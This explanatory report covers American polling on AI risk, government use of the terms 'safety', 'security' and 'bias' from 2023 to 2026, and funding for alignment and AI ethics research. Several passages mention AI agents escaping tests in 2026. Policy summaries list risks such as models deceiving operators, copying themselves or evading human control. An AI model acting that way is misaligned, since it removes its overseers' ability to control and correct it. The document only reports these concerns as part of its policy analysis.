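### Slowing down, pausing and stopping

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but how many want it to stop depends heavily on what stopping means. CBS found that very few thought AI development should stop completely. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. A stop that ends after safety tests is easier to support than a permanent one.

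In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue and 22% didn't know. Support for a pause was no higher than the 51% in Rethink Priorities' poll of April 2023, before any agent had broken out of a test. The two questions differ, so support may have risen anyway, but the incidents don't seem to have created an overwhelming majority for a pause.

Milder questions got clearer answers. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said too slow. In the Reuters poll, 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

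Most people in the CBS poll thought that the United States must develop AI to be competitive, and must do so faster than China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Many people evidently want both, so politicians can cite a poll in support of either policy, but only a forced choice shows which one people would give up.

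Although the slowdown that some AI executives called for was popular, Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of Americans were both worried about survival and distrustful of the people best known for warning about it. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the public believes in the danger because executives talked it up. People may have heard about it from somebody else, or may have decided that a company that can't keep its agents inside a test is dangerous, whatever its chief executive says.

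### Party and age

Democrats worry more than Republicans about nearly every AI risk, but the size of the gap varies. In ABC's poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap between the parties was much wider on economic inequality (66% to 36%), which they argued about long before AI, and narrower on people losing the ability to make their own decisions (68% to 55%).

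Politico sorted people by their 2024 presidential vote. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, a match that The Blaze, a conservative news site, emphasised. Another 26% of the left and 17% of the right chose the next answer, a "significant" risk. With a third answer included, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right. CBS concluded that views of AI don't closely follow age or party, so the pollsters disagree somewhat about how divided the country is.

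The polls are more consistent in showing that Republicans are not simply following President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. Among Republicans, 54% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with 76% of Democrats. The same share of Republicans told ABC that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. But 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans.

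Young people have become the most negative about AI. In ABC's poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought it was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of those under 30 thought it was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 or over. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest change among young adults, who had grown more sceptical about its effect on jobs and its use by businesses.

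The age pattern was reversed in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, where the oldest Americans were about twice as likely as the youngest to call each AI problem very important to manage. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since someone can think a technology needs careful management and still like it. But AI mostly recommended films in 2018, whereas in 2026 employers are trying to automate the first jobs that young people are looking for. Quinnipiac's March poll found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. Worry about employment is therefore a likelier explanation than worry about extinction for young people's attitudes, though none of these polls included a question about their reasons.

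People also rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. Although 57% told ABC that AI was bad for society, only 49% said it was bad for them personally, and 50% said it was good for them. Second Raven's interviews had suggested the same pattern. A person who finds a chatbot helpful at work can still want the government to restrain the company that made it.

### AI in the midterm campaign

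In a Quinnipiac poll before the congressional elections of 3 November, nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The question mentions no other issue, and a voter who prefers guardrails may still choose a candidate based on prices, immigration or abortion. In June, 6% of voters had listed AI among their two top issues. That figure is probably a better guide to how many might vote on AI, although it may have grown after July.

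Data centres were a large part of the reason AI entered some local campaigns. These vast buildings hold the computers that run AI systems, and neighbours complain about their noise and energy use. By late October, AI and data centres had become important issues in the race for governor of Ohio and in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, according to iDNES.cz. Some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the Trump administration's support for building more data centres.

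Pollsters also get much more consistent answers about data centres than about extinction.

| Oppose an AI data centre in their community | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | 85% | 76% | 55% |
| ABC News, October | 81% | 76% | 58% |

The figures in each pair differ by at most 4 points, while the headline results on the end of humanity ranged from 33% to 73%. Everybody can picture a large, noisy building at the edge of town, so small changes in wording hardly matter. Extinction is so remote from experience that people rely more on the question's wording to decide how to answer.

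A candidate can learn little about what voters think of alignment or bias from their opposition to a data centre. Someone may oppose the building because it raises electricity bills, and would oppose it just as strongly if the models inside were safe and fair. Safety campaigners may still welcome the opposition, since fewer data centres could slow progress towards the systems they fear. But if a candidate who opposed data centres won, it would be a mistake to credit public fear of extinction.

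Neither party had much of an advantage on AI. In ABC's poll, 26% trusted Democrats more to handle it, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. AP-NORC found 23%, 21% and 39%. Its figure for "neither" may be lower because it also let people say they trusted both parties equally, which nearly two in ten did. An issue affects votes most easily when voters can tell which party agrees with them, and in the autumn of 2026 most Americans who wanted AI under human control had not decided which party would do that.

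## 2023 to 2026: how governments used the words safety, security and bias

By autumn 2026, when large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted AI kept under human control, governments had been making policy under the names "AI safety" and "AI security" for three years. The officials mostly seem to have known which problems those words covered. British and American officials chose the words, and later changed them, largely to include one field or exclude another.

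### Three ways a label can affect policy

Voters might press for action on a vaguely defined risk. If half of the people who want "safe AI" are worried about their jobs and the other half about extinction, a legislator can pass a law that addresses neither concern and still claim to have satisfied everyone. Showing that this had happened would require evidence that politicians were responding to the public, such as a speech that cites polls or a vote that follows a shift in opinion, and that the law addressed a different danger from the one most of its supporters had in mind.

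Officials might also confuse the fields themselves. For example, a minister might fund checks for racial gaps in hiring software, believing that they would also help keep AI under control. Evidence of this confusion would be a policy whose remedies don't fit the risks it names, or an official who changes a policy once somebody explains the difference.

Or politicians might know the difference and pick a label to include one field or exclude another. If so, one would expect a definition, a list of exclusions and a change in what some agency does.

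Governments' deliberate choices about wording are the best documented, because a government has to tell its staff what to stop doing but doesn't announce that it is confused. A search of official documents will therefore tend to find deliberate choices, and finding little confusion there is only weak evidence that there was little.

### The Bletchley summit

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's briefing *AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition and suggested a broad one: preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether to one person or the whole world.

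The summit itself covered much less. The government limited it mainly to the most capable general-purpose models, and to the risks of misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and of losing control over advanced systems. It said it did not mean to play down misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought other bodies were better placed to deal with them, including its own regulators, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

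Officials clearly chose this label deliberately. Their briefing gives the broad meaning of "safety" and then lists which parts the summit would leave out, which they could not have done if they had confused bias with loss of control. The choice was not necessarily cynical, since about 100 people meeting for two days could not have covered everything.

According to Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, more than 100 organisations signed an open letter of objection to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, including Amnesty International and trade union federations from Britain, the United States and Europe. They complained that the summit concentrated on remote existential risks while people were already losing jobs through decisions made by algorithms, or being treated unfairly on loans because of their postcode. They wanted "safety" to be understood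 broadly, arguing that making AI "truly safe" also required tackling these harms, and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

The letter also objected to the guest list. Companies that build the most capable models had seats, and the workers whose employers use AI to manage them mostly did not. This objection is separate from the one about the summit's topic, since a summit on either loss of control or bias could have included more unions or been dominated by companies. The government had held a roundtable with civil society groups and four preparatory events with bodies such as the Royal Society, though attending a workshop in October gives less influence than attending the summit.

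Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They affirmed that fairness, accountability, privacy and bias mitigation were critically important and urgent. But their agenda for further work covered only frontier AI risks, which they planned to address by building a shared scientific understanding of them and developing national policies.

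Critics could reasonably call that distraction. Whether it set back bias work depends on what the other forums did about bias. At least one government was doing a good deal that week, as the United States issued the executive order described below two days before the summit opened. Britons surveyed shortly before the summit worried more about loss of control than about bias, so the summit's priorities matched theirs, but officials did not give public demand as a reason for its scope.

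### The British institute drops "safety"

At the time of the summit, Sunak's government also launched the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Its remit was wider than the summit's. In the launch announcement, the government promised that the institute would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

The founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas that early tests would probably cover:

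- capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for example in cyber attacks or biology
- effects on society, including biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to people trying to break them
- loss of control, for example through an ability to deceive human operators or to copy itself

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the UK's new Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said in the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change".

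Those two statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much about bias. Ten days later, Kyle said roughly that in a written statement that appears in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". This misdescribes the institute's stated priorities, because the founding paper included discrimination under one of its four areas. Kyle may still have been right about the staff's daily work, since the paper set out what tests would "likely" cover and the institute could have neglected that part of the plan.

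The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Other parts of Kyle's department remained responsible for bias, and he said the department was supporting work on discrimination through a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. Loss of control remained part of the institute's work after the change of name. Kyle cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and said the institute would be critical to dealing with this. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research.

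The word "security" excluded bias but kept alignment, which would have been hard to guess from the name. A member of the public would probably expect an AI Security Institute to deal with hackers. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* notes that the remit already included crime and security before the change, along with effects on society and the risk of AI becoming autonomous. It quotes critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI.

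Kyle also gave one reason consistent with voter pressure. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He cited no poll. The available polls could be used to support or dispute his claim, since Britons ranked bias low when they had to choose between risks but overwhelmingly wanted AI to treat people fairly. Most people had presumably never heard of the institute and so had no expectations of it.

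The renaming may also have been a response to American politics. Fortune (2025) noted that it came days after a summit in Paris where the US vice-president, JD Vance, called for less regulation of AI, and where the US and the UK both refused to sign the final declaration. Pairing "bias" with "freedom of speech" sounds more like an American conservative complaint than anything in the institute's founding paper. Kyle may have wanted to please Washington, but his public statements don't show it. Fortune also reported that the institute would explicitly stop working on disinformation. The press release did not mention disinformation, so this was probably the reporter's reading of "freedom of speech".

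### One American order for both fields

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The title put safety and security first, but the order covered both safety and bias, in separate sections.

The section on safety covered very capable models that could pose a serious risk to security. Biden's definition included examples such as models that could help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people look for a system's flaws). Until the Commerce Department set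 its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological data.

Other departments were responsible for the section on civil rights. Biden gave the attorney general a year to report on AI in the criminal justice system, including the use of risk assessments, such as those COMPAS produces, in sentencing, bail and parole. The Labor Department had to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring with AI. The housing department had to explain how tenant-screening software might break the law.

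Biden's executive order assigned model weights to Commerce and tenant screening to Housing, which shows that its drafters had not confused AI safety with bias. The sections did overlap a little, because the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs. Combining the two subjects in one order meant that both camps could support it, but also that anyone who hated one half had a reason to scrap the whole order.

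On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI along with 77 of Biden's other actions (Federal Register, 2025). The AI order was listed between one ending COVID vaccination requirements for federal workers and one imposing sanctions over the West Bank. In his statement of purpose, Trump attacked diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI. In their 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's AI order because, they said, it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the development of AI.

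Three days later Trump signed his own AI order, in which he called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (also in the Federal Register, 2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. He made no distinction between testing models for weapons risks and guidance on fair hiring.

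Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its guidance on how agencies use AI. Biden's version had separate categories for AI that affects people's rights and AI that affects their safety. The April 2025 replacement merged them into one category, "high-impact AI". This still included systems that affect civil rights, and agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them.

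### "Woke AI"

Trump did more to redefine "bias" in July 2025, with *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Federal agencies may now buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One of his examples, which right-biased news outlets had covered heavily, was an AI model that changed the race of America's founding fathers when users asked for pictures of them.

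Fairness researchers would agree that those pictures were wrong, but they would find the definition of DEI harder to accept. It includes discrimination by race or sex, which they also oppose, but also suppressing facts about race or sex, manipulating racial representation in a model's outputs, and building in concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An engineer who finds that a model prefers applicants with white-sounding names and adjusts it until the gap disappears would say she had removed a bias, but an official applying the order might consider the adjustment itself a bias.

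The order is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, allows exceptions for national security systems, and lets a company meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how private companies' models work. But because the government is a large customer, some companies may prefer to build one model that meets its requirements and sell that model to everyone.

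The order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI". This may be a stock phrase, or the drafters may have deliberately borrowed it from people who worry about extinction from AI. Either way, the order uses the strongest language of AI safety to complain about diversity policy.

### Whether the fight over bias hurt safety work

The repeal of Biden's order is the best evidence that safety work lost some support because of opposition to bias work. The order's requirement to report test results had nothing to do with DEI, but it was ended by a list of repeals whose stated purpose was largely to get rid of DEI.

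In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, had sent the institute's research partners a revised agreement. The new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from partners, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". If the report is accurate, whoever revised the agreement treated three terms for different kinds of work as one thing and deleted them all. None of these cases comes closer to showing official confusion, but the revisers may have deliberately removed the previous administration's vocabulary without caring much what each term meant.

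In February 2025 there were fears that job cuts would gut the institute, but it survived. Fortune noted at the time that gutting it would be at odds with the views of the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing. Lutnick announced that June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CIO Dive quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

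After complaining about that guise, Lutnick gave the centre a mostly national security agenda. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for foreign influence in systems made by America's adversaries. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed this on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as the old core mission under a new name. The group wanted the institute to survive, so it had good reason to describe the change that way, but the description seems fair on weapons and cyber attacks.

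Those examples did not include loss of control. In June 2025 an official could have argued that nobody had demonstrated it outside a laboratory, but that became much harder to argue after the summer of 2026.

By July 2025 the administration was distinguishing alignment research from work on bias and ethics. That month, on the same day as the order on woke AI, it published the AI action plan that Trump had ordered in January. The plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also called for investment in research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust, which covers much of what alignment researchers do.

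Some work did stall. In 2024 NIST set up a consortium to advise on measuring AI safety, and it grew to about 280 members. When NIST renamed and expanded the consortium in May 2026, FedScoop, which covers federal technology, called this the first news of the group in some time and said its work had been unclear. NIST said it was "restarting" a task group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have stopped, even though Lutnick had named its subject as a priority.

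The word "bias" also came back. ANSI (2026), which coordinates American technical standards, lists "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations" among the new consortium's task groups. The group shares its name with a research programme on the weaknesses of language models, run for the US intelligence agencies, so the group may spend little time on racial discrimination.

Safety work probably lost its name, a reporting rule and perhaps a year of some people's time because of the fight over bias. But even if the rule had been in an order of its own, an administration hostile to regulation might have repealed it in the same week and given a different reason. Republicans had two complaints about Biden's order, and the one about hindering innovation applied to safety reporting at least as much as to civil rights guidance.

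### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. AP reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

The accord's name is striking because the administration had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute. Controls and audits have to apply to the systems companies are building now, not to the superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. Someone who heard only the accord's name might think it dealt solely with superintelligence in the distant future, or that the companies had already built it.

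Voter pressure is a more plausible explanation here than in the earlier cases. The signing came five weeks before congressional elections, after a summer of news about escaped agents, and when polls showed overwhelming support for independent safety standards. But it also came less than three weeks after the heads of several AI companies had agreed that the industry should slow down, so the White House may have been responding to them, or to the incidents themselves. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what Trump's advisers were reading. Still, voters can take the accord as an answer to whichever danger they have in mind, as one would expect if politicians were responding to a vague demand.

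### Two sets of duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, avoids most of this trouble by focusing more on particular systems than on "safety" in general. It has one set of duties for high-risk uses of AI and another for the most capable models.

High-risk uses include choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit, marking exams and some police work, regardless of how capable the system is. Even a company that sells simple software for ranking job applications must examine the training data for possible biases, keep records, and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Some organisations, including public authorities, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system.

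The other set of duties applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", whatever they are used for. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 names four risks that developers who sign it must always examine: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

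If a bank uses a very capable model to decide on loans, both sets of duties apply, and meeting one does not satisfy the other. The developer has to check whether the model could escape control or help a terrorist, and those responsible for the lending system have to address whether it treats applicants fairly.

The separation isn't perfect, because the introductory text of the AI Act lists harmful bias and discrimination among the systemic risks that a general-purpose model might create, along with models that copy themselves. This makes sense, since a prejudice in one widely used model can appear in thousands of products. But bias is not among the four risks that the code requires every signatory to examine, so in practice the rules for the most capable models are mainly about safety in the narrower sense.

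Because the duties were separate, lawmakers could also postpone one set without the other. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. But the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by fines, took effect in August 2026 as planned.

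Rules on advanced models went ahead while rules against discrimination were delayed by sixteen months, as critics in 2023 had feared. But the Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies would need were late and businesses had complained about the burden, reasons unrelated to extinction. The same amendment also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which suggests that legislators had not lost interest in immediate harms.

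### Colorado and California

American states have kept the fields apart by passing separate laws. Colorado's SB 24-205 (2024) covers algorithmic discrimination, and California's SB 53 (2025) covers frontier models, the most capable ones.

| | Colorado, SB 24-205, as passed | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unlawful discrimination by AI against a person or group | An incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage |
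| Who has duties | Developers and users of AI that plays a substantial part in decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the system's impact every year, tell people when AI helps decide about them | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
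| What an individual gets | Reasons for an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, to a person where feasible | Protection for employees who report a danger |

A biased program for ranking job applications would fall under Colorado's law and almost certainly not under California's, because it would be far too small. One of the dangers described in California's law is a frontier model escaping its developer's control, whether or not anybody uses that model for hiring. Neither law depends on what people think "alignment" or "AI ethics" means. A legislator could support one law and oppose the other without contradicting herself, and a voter could learn which danger each one covers from its first few pages.

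California's law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but Colorado's legislators postponed theirs from February to June after businesses objected. When Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, he used Colorado's law as his example, arguing that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers. The order targeted state AI laws in general, including California's, but that term made Colorado's an easier target for a president who had spent the year campaigning against DEI.

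As in Europe, rules on discrimination were delayed while rules on advanced models were not. Distraction could explain this, as could hostility to anything called bias work, at least in the United States. The number of businesses affected could also explain it. Colorado's law would have affected every sizeable employer, landlord, insurer and lender in the state that uses AI for important decisions, and the European rules would affect many more. Only a handful of companies train models large enough for California's law to affect them, which gave far fewer businesses a reason to ask for a delay.

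## Who funds alignment, bias and ethics work, and whether public confusion moves the money

If public confusion between alignment, bias and ethics work does damage, it is likely to do so through funding, because a dollar spent on one field can't be spent on another. Alignment research gets far more philanthropic money than bias and ethics work. But the largest donor's stated reasons for its giving have little to do with public understanding, and the best-documented cuts to bias research came from an administration that disliked the work.

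### Donors to AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

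The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what Coefficient and ten other funders give. Coefficient accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total but a little over half of the 2026 total, because the digest includes $350 million for 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Both figures are rough, and Longview's is double what it had moved by June.

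How much the OpenAI Foundation gives to safety also depends on what counts as safety. In its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year for programmes including jobs, curing diseases and "AI resilience". AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of models and AI's effects on young people, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the money is for alignment.

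AI companies also pay for some outside research, but most of their alignment spending presumably goes on their own staff and computers, and they mostly don't disclose it. If one company employed 100 alignment researchers at $1 million each per year, including computing power, it would spend $100 million a year that none of these totals include.

### Foundations that fund ethics work

The main donors to AI ethics are older American foundations that came to AI through their work on civil rights, labour and democracy. In the week of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, ten of them, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, their aims included holding AI companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias.

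Six of the ten later joined Humanity AI, a coalition that Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced in October. Its ten members promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, which is less than Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

Only part of that money will go to ethics research. Humanity AI's priorities are democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* gives driverless cars and automated lending decisions as examples of "security". The British government had dropped bias from its AI Security Institute's remit eight months earlier, so a study of unfair lending could count as security work for an American foundation but not for the institute.

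Humanity AI's members make some grants themselves and others through a shared fund. The fund made its first grants, totalling $8 million, in May 2026, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, including Gebru's DAIR Institute, the AI Now Institute, which works on holding AI companies to account, and Kinfolk Tech, which will use its grant to reimagine how people remember through art and technology. The remaining $3 million was for a project to give communities a say in how AI is used. MacArthur separately gave AI Now $2 million to expand its work on national security and AI, according to MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*.

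### Government money

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of America's academic AI research. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, takes a random sample of 500 grants that the NSF's computing division made between 2018 and 2022 and sorts the AI grants by their main purpose. About 6% of the AI money went to robustness and safety, 2% to interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) and 2% to fairness.

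The analysts warn that these figures are approximate. The sample had only 100 grants a year, some of them not about AI, so a 2% share represents at most about two average-sized grants. The 6% mostly covers work on keeping systems reliable when they meet unfamiliar data or an attack, such as helping a camera recognise a stop sign in snow, so it is not a measure of alignment funding.

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million, according to its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million and was supporting some 60 projects in eight countries. Taxpayers provided only part of the money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that £5.6 million, about a fifth, came from OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute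 tests. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds also contributed.

### One professor's grants, counted three ways

In May 2024 the NSF gave $9 million for a platform on which academics can examine what happens inside large language models. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies interpretability, leads the project. *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (Northeastern University, 2024) describes the plan. In the NSF announcement, one official said the platform would help researchers explore what makes models "safe and secure", while another said it would foster "ethical and responsible AI development".

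Open Philanthropy also supported Bau's research. It gave $116,072 for a researcher in his lab (*Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2023) and $1,095,017 the following year (*Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research*, 2024). It filed both grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

| Definition | Grants that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
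| Narrow safety: the funder's stated purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI | Open Philanthropy's two | $1.2 million |
| Broad safety: any research meant to make AI safe | All three | $10.2 million |
| Ethics: research meant to make AI ethical, responsible or accountable | The NSF's | $9 million |

The $9 million grant is not in the narrow total but makes up most of the broad one, which is more than eight times as large. Adding the broad safety total to the ethics total counts that grant twice and gives $19.2 million, although the three grants come to only $10.2 million. A fourth answer is possible under the Federation of American Scientists' rules, which count general resources for AI research, such as computing clusters, as spending on capabilities.

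None of these counts is a mistake, because the same platform could help one researcher check whether a model has hidden goals and another check whether it relies on an applicant's postcode.

Some money also passes through two funders. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and the NSF passed it on to researchers, so adding up both funders' grants counts the $5 million twice. Open Philanthropy again filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, but the 11 projects that shared $10.9 million in June 2024 (Cooper, 2024) included work on self-driving cars and power grids. According to the NSF, one project would both prevent bias and discrimination and align AI systems with human values.

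The word "alignment" in a grant's description doesn't establish what kind of work the grant funds. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 NSF award that includes work on "alignment safety", which there means matching a model's answers to what users want, especially by avoiding false or misleading information.

Timing also complicates these figures. Coefficient's annual figures are commitments, and some of its grants run for years. For instance, it recommended more than $70 million for the safety laboratory Redwood Research over two years. Humanity AI's $500 million is pledged over the next five years. Even for a single funder and year, estimates differ. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, not $351 million, probably because it counts everything in two of Coefficient's funds.

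Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole gap between the two groups of donors. Coefficient alone committed about three and a half times as much in 2025 as Humanity AI plans to give in an average year, and much of Humanity AI's money is for subjects such as education and culture. An exact ratio, though, would depend mostly on the definitions used.

### Whether one field's gain is the other's loss

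There is little sign that extinction warnings have drawn private donors away from work on present harms. Coefficient's AI programme grew while the ethics foundations also increased their pledges, from $200 million in 2023 to $500 million in 2025. Some of this may be money the foundations would have spent anyway under another heading, but if the warnings had drawn them away, their pledges would probably have shrunk.

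The two groups also want different things. If Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in alignment, they might well give more to global health or farm animal welfare, which Coefficient also funds, rather than to research on biased hiring. The Ford Foundation works on inequality, so if it left AI, its money would probably stay with civil rights or labour groups. As with the grants Swoboda and colleagues examined, growth on both sides doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings.

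The OpenAI Foundation comes closer to a direct trade-off, because it funds both AI resilience and community groups, and with a fixed budget, more for one means less for the other. In December 2025 it gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups. But these grants are mostly not for studying bias, and both programmes also compete for money with medical research, another of the foundation's priorities.

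A government agency with a fixed budget offers better evidence on whether public confusion moves the money. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled a batch of grants midway. The Daily Record's *‘I was shocked and saddened’* (2025) reports that the people affected included a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information and others helping people detect deepfakes. *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* (Lakhani, 2025) reports that by September the cancellations covered more than 1,600 grants, and that a judge had declined to halt them while a lawsuit continued.

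The NSF continued to fund interpretability research. In July 2026 George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) announced $674,100 over five years for Ziyu Yao to study the internal mechanisms of language models. An agency that cancels a bias study and later funds an interpretability study may appear to have moved money from bias research to interpretability.

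The NSF's wider record doesn't fit the view that cancelled fairness grants paid for alignment grants. The Association of American Universities reports that the NSF made about 8,650 awards in fiscal year 2025, the fewest since 1985 and 24% below the average for the previous four years. The NSF has also archived its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, although the programme may simply have ended as planned. Because the NSF made fewer grants overall, money from a cancelled fairness grant may not have gone to alignment. Showing that it did would require tracing the money to its next use.

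Companies have cut both ethics and alignment teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, when its new owner, Elon Musk, laid off about half the staff. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts, though Microsoft kept a separate office for responsible AI. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

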